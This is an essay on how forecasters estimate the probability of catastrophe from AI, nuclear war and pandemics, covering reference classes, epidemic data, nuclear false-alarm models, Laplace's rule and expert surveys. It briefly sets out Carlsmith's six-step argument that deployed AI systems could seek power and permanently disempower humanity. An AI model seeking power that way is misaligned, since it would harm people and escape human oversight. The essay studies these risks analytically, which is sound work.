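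Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects the other main accounts of probability as well as those that define probability as a frequency. A follower of Ramsey can avoid it by letting people hold any consistent opinions. But if she also wants their opinions to fit past experience, they have to decide which experience is relevant.

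For AI, the choice of past cases makes a very large difference. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, looked for cases that might resemble the arrival of superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. The table gives some of the results for a 50-year period.

| Reference class | What it measures | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
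| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A much more intelligent species appears | Share of other species that die out | 0 | 67% | 6.69% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and supernovae | Chance of human extinction | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | Chance of human extinction | 0.61% | 6.33% | 3.94% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that one kills 8 billion people | 0 | 0.104% | 0.07% |
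| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.29% |

The average for intelligent species is more than a thousand times the average for asteroids and similar threats. The resulting chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one combines the classes.

Critics call this kind of exercise "reference-class tennis", because each side can always respond with another reference class. Freitas-Groff replies that it at least shows which comparison a high or low estimate depends on. That seems fair, since someone who is very worried about AI probably has the effect of humans on other animals in mind, and someone who isn't may be thinking of earlier inventions. But we can't tell from the numbers in the table which of them is right, and Narayanan and Kapoor reject such comparisons altogether.

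### Four centuries of epidemics

Natural pandemics are the best documented of the three dangers. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) covers 395 epidemics that began and ended between 1600 and 1945. The data stop in 1945 because the study's aim was to see how epidemics behave without treatment, and vaccines and drugs ended many of the later ones. Both a duration and a death toll were available for 182 of the epidemics.

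They measured each epidemic by its intensity, which is the number of deaths per year as a share of the world's population. The influenza of 1918 to 1920 killed about 32 million people in three years, which is an intensity of 5.7 deaths per thousand people per year. The chance that an epidemic reaches at least intensity *i* closely follows this curve:

*H*(*i*) = 0.38 × [1 + 1.40 × (*i* − 0.001) / 0.0113]^(−1/1.40)

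The formula includes 0.38 because only 38% of the epidemics exceeded an intensity of 0.001, where the curve starts. It gives about a 0.35% chance, or one in 285, that an epidemic exceeds an intensity of 5.7. Among very intense epidemics, those ten times as intense are only about five times rarer.

Marani and colleagues calculated a yearly probability by combining this curve with the number of epidemics that break out each year, which has varied ninefold. At the 2000 to 2019 rate, an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza has a 0.25% chance of occurring each year, or once in 400 years. Around 1918, when epidemics were more frequent, the chance was 1.1%. The researchers add that environmental change could triple the current rate in the coming decades, which would shorten the interval to 127 years.

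This is much more evidence than anyone has for AI. A yearly chance of 0.25% is about 17% by 2100. But the 1918 influenza killed less than 2% of humanity, and the XPT's threshold was 10%. Killing 10% would take an intensity of 100 for one year, or 20 for five years. The curve gives about a 2.4% chance of an intensity of 100 by 2100, and 7% for 20. Both are well above the 1% that the superforecasters gave for a natural pandemic of this size, although the 7% assumes that every such epidemic would last the full five years.

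The superforecasters could have good reasons for going lower, since the curve describes epidemics that medicine did not stop, but they could also be wrong. Even here people have to choose a reference class, because the starting date matters. Marani and colleagues chose 1600 because public records of deaths became more common in the 17th century, but this leaves out the Black Death of the 14th century, which probably killed more than a tenth of humanity.

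Estimating the risk of extinction requires extrapolating much further from the data. In a conference abstract from the same year, Marani and colleagues extended their curve to a pandemic that kills most of humanity. They found that one should happen at least once in 12,000 years on average, even if a vaccine or treatment became available within a year. That is a chance of at least 0.6% by 2100. The superforecasters' median for extinction from a natural pathogen was 0.0018%, more than 300 times lower. Both could be right, because a pandemic could kill most people without killing everyone. But the historical record doesn't show how likely that is, and the curve contains no information about who might survive, such as people on remote islands or people who happen to be immune.

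The published error margins don't cover this gap. Marani and colleagues tested their results by randomly changing every recorded intensity by up to 50%, and their 400-year estimate only varied between 332 and 489 years. This shows that errors in old death counts hardly matter, but not that the curve keeps its shape at intensities up to a hundred times higher than any in the data.

### Engineered pandemics

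For engineered pandemics there is no such record, and the natural one may be a poor guide, since natural pathogens don't evolve to kill as many people as possible. Published estimates differ more for engineered pandemics than for AI. Aird (2020) collected estimates of existential risk in a public database, and converted to a century or so they include:

- 0.0001%, from Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong in 2015, for synthetic biology
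- 0.0002%, from James Fodor in 2020, in a reply to Ord
- about 0.02%, from Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie in 2017, for biological war and terrorism
- 2%, the median in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 survey
- 3%, from Ord

The highest of these is about 30,000 times the lowest. The AI estimates in the same database run from 0.05% to 50%, a factor of 1,000, excluding one that Pamlin and Armstrong gave as a range starting at zero. Aird warns that the estimates don't all describe the same event and that many of the estimators had probably seen one another's numbers. If they had, the spread of independent opinion could be even wider.

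Knowing a lot about a related danger doesn't necessarily help estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Biologists understand pathogens far better than anyone understands future AI, but the probability of an engineered pandemic depends mostly on whether someone would want to cause one and be able to.

### False alarms and nuclear war

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, so anyone who estimates the chance of nuclear war has to work from near misses. Hellman explains in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that engineers can estimate the chance of a disaster from the steps that could lead to it, even if it has never happened.

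*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) applied this method to one route to war, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches its missiles in response. In the American system, operators first check the signal of a possible attack in a Missile Display Conference. If a different kind of sensor confirms it, they call a Threat Assessment Conference. If they are still confident, they call a Missile Attack Conference, and the president has to decide whether to launch.

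Some of these steps have happened often enough to count. From 1977 to 1983 there were between 43 and 255 display conferences a year. Three of those years had two threat assessments each, and the other four had none. Barrett and colleagues know of no Missile Attack Conference in the United States. They know of one rough equivalent in Russia, in 1995, when a Norwegian research rocket looked like an American missile.

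The other steps need assumptions. Barrett and colleagues put the yearly chance of a crisis between the two countries at 0 to 6%, with 2% as the most likely value because they count the Cuban Missile Crisis as one crisis in 50 years. For the chance that a leader would launch, they first treat every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then adjust for the times when leaders could have launched and didn't. After one such case, this method gives an average chance of one in three that a leader would launch the next time.

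The median estimate is 0.9% a year, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would believe an alarm only during a crisis, the median falls to 0.3%. Barrett and colleagues say that readers should pay more attention to the ranges than to particular values. Over 74 years, 0.9% a year gives a 49% chance, while the ends of the interval give about 1.5% and more than 99%. So even a detailed model that uses real counts is compatible with almost any probability for the rest of the century.

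The model also relies on counts of false alarms that are more than 40 years old, because the American military stopped releasing them in the 1980s. Because of how the model handles missing data, fewer false alarms reduce the estimated risk less than one would expect. They also mean fewer harmless cases, which raises the estimated chance that the next alarm escalates. The model only covers events up to the launch, so someone who wants the probability of a catastrophe still has to estimate how many people would die.

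Barrett and colleagues put the chance of an inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 2% a year on average. They test this against history: if the yearly chance were above 8%, the chance of no such war in the 37 years from 1975 to 2012 would have been less than 5%. Their estimate passes this test, but so would any estimate below 8%. RAND has since noted that the United States doesn't appear to have a consistent method for assessing this risk.

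Specialists don't agree much either. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports estimates from 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters of the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The experts' median was 5%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 1% to 18.5%. The superforecasters' median was 1%, and the middle half ran from 0.15% to 2.3%.

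People with high estimates cited conflicts between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the weakening of arms control. People with low estimates pointed out that nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and argued that leaders don't want to die. Hardly anyone in either group would have learned anything new from the other's reasons, but they disagreed about how much weight each fact deserved.

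The superforecasters' 1% is also hard to reconcile with the XPT, where superforecasters in 2022 gave a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. That would be about 80 times as many deaths as in the event the 2024 study asked about, so it should be less likely, even with five more years in which to happen. The two panels had different members, and the first answered in the year Russia invaded Ukraine. Still, the evidence apparently doesn't determine the nuclear figure to within a factor of two.

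In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records disagreed even more widely about the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear explosion over London in the following month. The highest estimate was 0.02%, about four million times the lowest, according to a 2025 article from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

### An argument in six steps

The closest thing to a fault tree for AI is Carlsmith's calculation, whose first four steps come to about 14%. The full version, in a 2021 report he wrote while working at the funder Open Philanthropy, has two more steps, ending in an existential catastrophe by 2070.

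| Step | Probability | All steps so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan and act strategically | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
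| This ends with nearly all of humanity permanently without power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith therefore put the risk at about 5%. About a year later, he raised it to more than 10%.

Small changes to the first five probabilities can double or halve the result. If they had been 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, the total would have been 10.4%. If each had been lower by the same proportion, it would have been about 2.6%. It's hard to imagine evidence precise enough to distinguish 40% from 46% on how difficult safe AI is to build.

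The estimate also depends on how the argument is divided into steps. One reviewer of Carlsmith's report reorganised the argument into three steps, gave them probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, and got about 77% overall. The reviewer thought that many things have to go right for humanity to survive, whereas Carlsmith's version makes it look as if many things have to go wrong for it to die out.

Carlsmith's report and Barrett and colleagues' nuclear model both multiply a series of probabilities. Barrett and colleagues could count alarms for some of their steps, while Carlsmith had to judge all six of his. This gives the nuclear estimate an advantage, but a smaller one than it seems, because nobody has data on whether a leader would launch, which is the step that matters most in that model.

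AI may also suit this kind of analysis less well. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, traces this analysis to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors. Engineers could list the ways a reactor might fail because they knew its parts and how people would use it. AI systems do many different things in settings their makers didn't foresee, and can fail in ways that hide the mistake. Jackson and colleagues find that researchers have described catastrophic AI scenarios in increasing detail but have few ways to estimate how likely each one is. Some researchers now report bands of risk instead of single probabilities.

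### The same rule for nuclear weapons and AI

One way to put the dangers on an equal footing is to apply the same formula to each. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to get a probability from a record in which something has never happened. Assume that the event has the same unknown chance *p* every year, and that before you look at the record, every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *n* years without the event, lower values become more plausible, because each value gets a weight of

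(1 − *p*)^*n*

Averaging over all the values with these weights gives a chance of (*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1) that the next *m* years will be free of the event too. The chance of at least one event in those years is therefore

*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

There are 74 years left until 2100, so *m* is 74.

| Event | Years without it | Chance by 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons used in war, counting from 1945 | 81 | 47% |
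| AI catastrophe, counting from 1956 | 70 | 51% |
| AI catastrophe, counting from 2022 | 4 | 94% |

A summer workshop at Dartmouth College gave the field of AI its name in 1956, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Either year is a reasonable starting point for the estimate, but the choice changes the result by 43 percentage points.

The 94% comes almost entirely from the starting assumption that every yearly chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Under that assumption, the average chance is 50% a year, and with no record at all the formula gives 99% by 2100. Four years without the event lower this to 94%. The formula would give the same result for any event with the same four-year record, including the Eiffel Tower falling over if someone ignored everything before 2022.

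Starting in 1956 gives a more moderate number, but only because the formula wrongly counts 1956 and 2026 as equally good tests. A computer from 1956 could not have caused a catastrophe, however dangerous AI may turn out to be, so the lack of one then is no evidence about the risk from AI. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, could have killed people in every year since 1945, so each of those years was a test of some kind, although the arsenals and the politics changed.

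A different starting assumption shows how little the AI record changes the estimate. Suppose someone starts with an average estimate of a 1 in 1,000 chance per year, and is as confident in it as if they had already seen 998 extra years without the event. The chance by 2100 is then 6.4% for nuclear use and between 6.5% and 6.9% for AI, depending on the starting year chosen for the AI record, compared with 6.9% with no record at all. The nuclear result therefore also depends heavily on the starting assumption.

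But the nuclear record does rule out high yearly probabilities. If the chance of nuclear use were 3.6% a year, the chance of 81 years without it would be only 5%. At the same 5% threshold, four years without an AI catastrophe rule out only yearly chances above 53%, and few people held estimates that high.

Even the nuclear calculation has a reference class problem. It starts just after Nagasaki, so it leaves out the only year in which anyone used nuclear weapons. Counting 1945 as a year with an event raises the result from 47% to 72%. The year 1945 may well be a special case, because only one country had the bomb and nobody could retaliate, but that is a judgement about which cases are alike and can't be derived from the formula.

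The 47% is also the probability of any nuclear use in war, even of a single small weapon. For it to agree with the superforecasters' 4% for a catastrophe, about one in 12 conflicts in which nuclear weapons are used would have to kill more than a tenth of humanity. The record since 1945 provides no basis for estimating that fraction.

### When the argument itself could be wrong

An estimate can also be wrong because the reasoning behind it is wrong. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg point out that this matters most for very small probabilities. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

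*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* given *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* given not *A*) × *P*(not *A*)

Suppose scientists argue that a disaster has a chance of 1 in a million. Suppose there is a 1% chance that they have made a serious mistake, and that if they have, the chance of the disaster is 1%. Then

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

The risk is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the scientists' estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

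The correction raises low estimates by a much larger proportion than high ones. With the same two figures of 1%, the superforecasters' estimate for extinction from a natural pathogen would rise from 0.0018% to about 0.012%, while their estimate for AI would rise from 0.38% to 0.386%. AI extinction would then be about 33 times as likely as natural-pandemic extinction, instead of 211 times. The order stays the same, but the difference between very small risks can nearly disappear. Risks of 1 in a million and 1 in 100 million would both become about 1 in 10,000.

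This is a good reason to distrust tiny probabilities that depend on a single argument, but we still have to estimate the risk if the argument fails. Giving 1% for every danger is the kind of misplaced humility that titotal warns about, because a mistake in calculating asteroid impacts would not make it at all likely that an asteroid will kill everyone this century. Astronomers have several independent ways to check how often asteroids hit, so if one calculation fails, the others still support a low estimate. We have no particular number to fall back on if Carlsmith's argument fails.

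Allowing for mistakes can also lower a large estimate. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Carlsmith's argument is badly wrong, and that the risk is 1% if it is. His estimate of 5.1% would fall to about 3.9%.

### What survivors can count

We can't infer from humanity's survival so far that the risk of extinction is low, because nobody would be left to record an extinction. If 1,000 planets each had a civilisation with an even chance of extinction every century, about 125 civilisations would be left after three centuries. Historians on those 125 planets would all find that their civilisation had never gone extinct, just as historians on 1,000 perfectly safe planets would.

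Survival is still some evidence of safety, since a civilisation is more likely to last long enough to study its own history if its planet is safe. But survivors can become far too confident if they treat a record without catastrophes like a machine's record without breakdowns.

The bias gets stronger as the disaster gets worse. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would leave most people alive to record it, so the absence of such pandemics since 1600 is fairly good evidence that they are rare. A full nuclear war in 1962 would also have left survivors, but probably fewer people with the time and money to count false alarms. The record of near misses is biased too, because worlds with more close calls are more likely to have had a war. People who study close calls from a peaceful world may therefore be looking at an unusually short list.

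AI has no record for this selection effect to distort, but the effect can distort some of the comparisons people use for AI. Freitas-Groff notes that we may live on a planet with unusually low natural risks compared with man-made ones. If so, the low figures for asteroids and supernovae in the table of reference classes are a poor guide to AI, because natural dangers had to be low for anyone to be here, and nothing similar guarantees that a new technology is safe.

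### Poor evidence or unstable numbers

Some people who give estimates for AI catastrophe say their numbers are unstable. Aird's database quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano on his own figures: "If you asked me a second time you'll get all different numbers." Stuart Armstrong said in 2014 that his estimate "fluctuates a lot".

This suggests a milder conclusion than Keynes's. Perhaps the numbers for AI and nuclear war can be compared, but the AI number is more likely to change within a year. On this view, thin evidence affects how long a comparison stays valid, and someone who has to make one bet today can ignore the difference in evidence.

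The stability of an estimate depends on how far news would move it and how likely that news is. In the 2024 nuclear study, the median expert would multiply their estimate by four if somebody deliberately detonated a nuclear weapon (other than in a test) by 2030, and the median superforecaster would multiply theirs by 6.7. In the XPT, superforecasters raised their estimate of extinction from AI about fourfold when they assumed that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070. These increases are similar in size, so the AI estimate is less stable mainly because relevant news is more frequent. News about AI comes out all the time, whereas the experts gave a deliberate detonation only a 1% chance and the superforecasters 0.5%.

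A foundation that is about to hire people for ten years might reasonably keep some money back until it knows more about AI, even if its current estimates for AI and nuclear war are identical. Unequal evidence matters little to a foundation that can change its plans every year.

The milder conclusion doesn't cover every case. Christiano's remark was about being asked again without having learned anything new. If a person's answer changes when the evidence hasn't, they may have no settled opinion to compare, and the ranges that some statisticians prefer describe their view better than any single number. The same applies to a formula whose answer moves from 51% to 94% depending on the starting year, so "unstable" is too mild a word for such a number.

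For disasters that kill a few million people, the evidence is very unequal, because Marani and colleagues have data on dozens of epidemics and nobody has anything similar for AI. The evidence is less unequal for extinction. The epidemic curve stops far short of everyone dying, and the nuclear model covers events only up to the launch of the missiles. Estimates of extinction from all three dangers therefore depend on what people think would happen to the last survivors, and the evidence on that is poor in each case.

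## Who is asked

When the evidence is this poor, an estimate depends heavily on who makes it. The XPT's specialists usually gave higher probabilities for the danger they study than the superforecasters did, but the gap varied a lot. Each number below is the specialists' median divided by the superforecasters' median, so 2 means the specialists thought the event twice as likely.

| Danger | A smaller disaster | Over 10% of humanity dead, by 2100 | Extinction, by 2100 |
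| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 0.9 (50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050) | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1.1 (over 1,000 deaths, by 2030) | 2 | 7.4 |
| Engineered pathogens | 2.6 (over 1% of humanity dead) | 3.8 | 100 |
| Natural pathogens | 2.2 (over 1% of humanity dead) | 0.85 | 5.6 |

The medians come from Hadshar, Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute. All the ratios are for the XPT except the 0.9 for AI, which comes from the institute's newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that LEAP's median expert gave such a disaster a 62% chance and its median superforecaster gave it 70%.

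The gap between experts and superforecasters grows with the size of the disaster, except for natural pathogens. Nuclear experts and superforecasters nearly agree on the chance that a nuclear weapon will kill more than a thousand people by 2030 (4.5% and 4%, though only four nuclear experts answered). They disagree much more about the chance that nuclear weapons will kill everyone.

The gap between the panels differs from risk to risk, so the ranking can change with the panel. The specialists' estimate for catastrophe is 5.6 times the superforecasters' for AI, but only twice theirs for nuclear weapons. As a result, the specialists put AI first, by 12% to 8%, while the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first, by 4% to 2.13%. For extinction, both panels rank AI and nuclear weapons in the same order, but only the specialists rank pathogens above nuclear weapons. Mixing the panels widens the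 range further. An AI catastrophe is three times as likely as a nuclear one if AI experts estimate the AI risk and superforecasters the nuclear risk, but about a quarter as likely if superforecasters estimate the AI risk and nuclear experts the nuclear risk.

Neither reversal is very secure. In the 2024 nuclear study by Williams and colleagues, the median of the 110 experts was five times that of the superforecasters. That study asked about a smaller disaster, but the result suggests that the XPT's twofold gap may be partly due to its having only 13 nuclear experts. If the gap had been fivefold, the XPT's nuclear experts would have given 20%, and nuclear weapons would still have ranked above AI.

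The pathogen reversal depends on seven biorisk experts, whose answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. They gave a 1% chance that an engineered pathogen would cause extinction by 2100. Yet their median forecast for the number of biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, for both states and other groups. The superforecasters, who thought extinction a hundred times less likely, expected more of these attacks. Williams suggests that the experts may have been thinking of routes the questions left out, such as an AI releasing a pathogen.

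### Nuclear risk according to other experts

For nuclear weapons, the Forecasting Research Institute also gives the medians of people who specialise in something else:

| Who answered | Number | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 88 | 4% | 0.074% |
| Nuclear experts | 13 | 8% | 0.55% |
| Experts on other dangers | 45 (44 on extinction) | 8% | 0.19% |
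| Generalists in existential risk | 15 (14 on extinction) | 7.24% | 0.7% |
| College graduates, in a parallel survey | 478 | 10% | 2% |

Nuclear experts gave a nuclear catastrophe a probability of 8%, twice the superforecasters' figure. Experts on other dangers also gave 8%, so knowledge of nuclear weapons evidently doesn't explain the difference. It might explain part of the difference on extinction, where the nuclear experts' median was almost three times that of the other experts, though the generalists' median was higher still.

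The tournament had about 30 AI specialists and 14 biorisk specialists, so these specialists probably make up most of the "experts on other dangers". If we use that group's answer in the nuclear row, AI still ranks first for catastrophe, by 12% to 8%. The order in the expert column therefore doesn't depend on nuclear experts being unusually relaxed about their own subject. It could still depend on AI experts being unusually worried about theirs. Comparing the AI experts' 12% with the nuclear experts' forecasts for AI would test this.

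The college graduates gave 2% for extinction from AI as well, so on their medians the two dangers are tied.

### Disagreement within a panel

Estimates differ much more within panels than between them. Even excluding answers of exactly zero, the highest superforecaster estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest.

Two unusual people can produce a range like that, so the middle 90% of all participants' non-zero answers is a better guide. These answers ran from about 0.0001% to 37% for AI, a factor of roughly 400,000, and from about 0.0007% to 4% for nuclear weapons, a factor of less than 6,000. The AI range therefore has a much higher top than the nuclear range but also a lower bottom. Many of the least worried participants may have ranked the two dangers in the opposite order from the most worried, though the people at the bottom of one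 range aren't necessarily at the bottom of the other.

Prominent AI researchers disagree in the same way. Axios reports that Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety, has put the chance of doom from AI at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. A survey's ranking of the two risks would therefore depend on which of them answered it.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in its experts' forecasts to the uncertainty that each person expressed and about half to disagreement between people. In this panel, the choice of expert therefore matters about as much as any one expert's own uncertainty.

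More discussion doesn't seem to close these gaps. After the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, some very worried about AI and some sceptical. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. The participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject and hardly converged, although Karger thought they understood one another's arguments by the end.

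The two groups agreed that AI had about a 90% chance of outperforming people in nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. The worried group gave a 40% chance of a broader set of terrible outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when AI would become dangerous. The choice of panel may matter far less to somebody who cares about the next thousand years than to somebody comparing risks up to 2100.

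### From 12% to 5%

Four years after the XPT, the same institute got a much lower number from a different group of AI experts. The LEAP survey of 19 May to 10 June 2026 included almost the same question about an AI catastrophe. The LEAP medians below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) and from its report on that survey.

| AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
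| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, assuming slow AI progress to 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, assuming rapid AI progress to 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The fall from 12% to 5% is surprising because AI advanced very quickly between the two surveys. Expectations of slower progress can't fully explain it. Even assuming the rapid scenario, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the LEAP experts gave a lower figure for 2100 than the XPT's experts gave without that assumption.

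Recruitment probably explains a good part of the difference. The XPT's 30 AI experts had signed up for months of debate about existential risk. LEAP's experts come from a wider range of jobs. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The panel may have changed somewhat by the following summer, but it probably didn't become a group of existential risk specialists.

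The experts' forecasts for a catastrophe from any cause support this explanation, falling from 20% in the XPT to 10% in LEAP. If people had only changed their minds about AI, their estimates of the other dangers should have stayed about the same. A generally less worried panel would give lower estimates for every danger, because XPT participants who gave high estimates for one danger tended to give high estimates for the others.

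A calmer panel wouldn't by itself explain the figures for 2030. The XPT experts' 0.35% covered about eight years and the LEAP experts' 0.3% only four and a half, so the implied yearly risk is about 50% higher in LEAP. Perhaps the LEAP experts worry less about AI in general but have also noticed how fast it is improving.

Wording could also matter, because LEAP asked about a catastrophe "directly caused by AI" and some people may have left out a war or pandemic in which AI only played a part. Chance also matters because the groups were small. If the XPT's 30 experts were a random sample of their field, a standard 95% interval for the field's median would run from the 10th lowest of their answers to the 21st. For the seven biorisk experts, it would run from the lowest answer to the highest.

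The institute could separate these explanations. It could put the old question to the XPT's AI experts again to see how far they have changed their minds. It could give the XPT's exact wording to a random half of LEAP and the current wording to the rest. It could also report LEAP's medians separately for people who work on existential risk and people who don't. Until somebody runs these checks, we shouldn't treat the fall from 12% to 5% as a sign that AI experts have become less worried.

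### Worried people volunteer

People often choose to study a danger because they already think it is serious. Among those who study it, the most worried may also be the most willing to answer a survey about it. A contributor to the online discussion *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* argued for this reason that the typical AI expert is probably less worried than the published medians suggest.

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers. A hundred of them put the risk of catastrophe at 20%, 300 put it at 5% and 600 put it at 0.5%, so the median is 0.5%. Suppose also that half of the first group answers a survey, but only a fifth of the second and a twentieth of the third. The survey gets 50, 60 and 30 answers, and its median is 5%, ten times the field's median, although nobody exaggerated. If researchers in another field respond at the same rate whatever their estimates, that field's survey median will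 be about right, and a table that compares the two fields will be misleading.

The XPT was susceptible to this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited some experts through organisations working on existential risk and through an online forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The institute believes that its biorisk experts were more worried than, for example, people at a global health security conference would be. Eight of the original 14 biorisk experts were graduate students. About 42% of the tournament's experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

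Experts also dropped out much more often, at 51% against 19%, according to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. Dropout doesn't explain every change in the results, because the biorisk experts' estimate for extinction from engineered pathogens also rose slightly among those who answered both surveys.

Selection can have a large effect on survey estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of an audience at Harvard University before and after Soares gave a talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Before the talk, the median answer among the 89 people who completed both surveys was a 40–60% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. In a 2023 survey, the median answer to a similar question among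 1,321 AI researchers was 5%.

Some of this tenfold gap has other causes. The Harvard respondents were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, chose from ranges instead of filling in a blank, and answered more than two years later. But the audience was very different from other people at the university. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, compared with about 40% in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates.

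### Does knowledge cause the worry?

Specialists can reply that they are worried because of what they have learned. An engineer who inspects bridges may be more nervous about a particular bridge than the people who drive across it, and we should listen to her. If AI experts came to their views in the same way, correcting their estimates downward would discard the most useful information in the survey.

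The Harvard results give this reply little support. People who said they already knew a lot about the arguments were no more worried before the talk than people who knew little. Afterwards, 60% of those with little prior knowledge raised their estimates, while none of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. But everyone there had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, so the beginners may have been more worried than most, which could have hidden any effect of knowledge.

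The 2023 survey of AI researchers lends more support to the specialists' view. Its median of 5% is higher than the 3% that the XPT's AI experts gave for extinction, even though the XPT recruited partly among people who worry about such risks. The survey's question was broader, since it included a permanent loss of human power and set no deadline. Still, concern about AI clearly isn't limited to a small circle of existential risk researchers.

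Selection and knowledge would each make specialists more worried than outsiders, so comparing the two groups can't show which explains the gap. Researchers could instead ask students how worried they are about a danger before they choose a field, and again ten years later. If the future specialists were already more worried at the start, selection would explain at least part of the gap. If they became more worried only as they studied, knowledge would be the better explanation.

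The contests that identify superforecasters could also reward people who habitually expect nothing to happen, because most past questions covered only a year or two, and the world usually changes little in that time. Someone who assigns zero probability to events that really have a 1% chance will get through 50 independent questions without a mistake about 61% of the time. In the XPT, all five participants who gave human extinction by 2100 a probability of exactly zero were superforecasters, though they may have been rounding.

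But LEAP's superforecasters thought a smaller AI disaster more likely than the experts did, so superforecasters don't generally assume that nothing will happen. If they have a bias, it seems to concern events far worse than any in the historical record. That bias could affect their AI forecasts more than their nuclear ones, because nuclear weapons have already destroyed cities.

### One panel for every danger

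A table that uses AI experts' estimates for AI and nuclear experts' estimates for nuclear catastrophe mixes differences between the dangers with differences between the professions. If AI experts are inclined to give higher numbers than nuclear experts, AI will rank higher even if the dangers are equal. The obvious remedy is to have the same people estimate every risk.

This does remove at least one odd result, the high position of pathogens in the specialists' extinction column. Williams notes that pathogens come last when one group answers every row, whether that group is the superforecasters, the generalists in existential risk or all the experts together.

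With a single panel, researchers can also compare answers person by person. LEAP asked its experts about an AI catastrophe and about a catastrophe from any cause, and the Forecasting Research Institute then divided each person's first answer by their second. The median expert attributed about 30% of the total risk this century to AI if progress is slow, and about 67% if it is rapid. This share stays the same if someone doubles both probabilities out of general pessimism. LEAP didn't divide the rest of the risk between nuclear war and pandemics, so its results can't be used to rank all three dangers, but a survey that did could use the same method.

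AI's share of the total still varies between panels, though, so the comparison depends on which panel we use. The XPT's superforecasters gave 2.13% for AI and 9.05% for all causes, a share of about 24%. LEAP's experts, without any assumption about progress, gave 5% and 10%, a share of 50%. The institute also asks four leading AI models for forecasts, and their medians in September 2026 were 12.3% and 19%, a share of about 65%. These shares are rough because each divides one median by another, and the superforecasters answered four years earlier.

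When the same people are asked about every danger, they have to answer some questions outside their expertise. AI experts may know little about arms control, and few nuclear experts follow AI research. A panel of superforecasters avoids favouring one field, but if its members expect the future to resemble the past, their estimates could still be too low for AI and about right for nuclear war. A better survey would ask equal numbers of AI experts, nuclear experts and biologists about every danger, and publish each profession's ranking. If all three ranked the dangers in the same order, it would be hard to blame that order on any one profession.

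### Weighting experts by test questions

Researchers can give more weight to people who show that they judge uncertainty well, instead of choosing between panels. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known method for doing this. Researchers have used it for volcanoes, ice sheets and nuclear reactor accidents.

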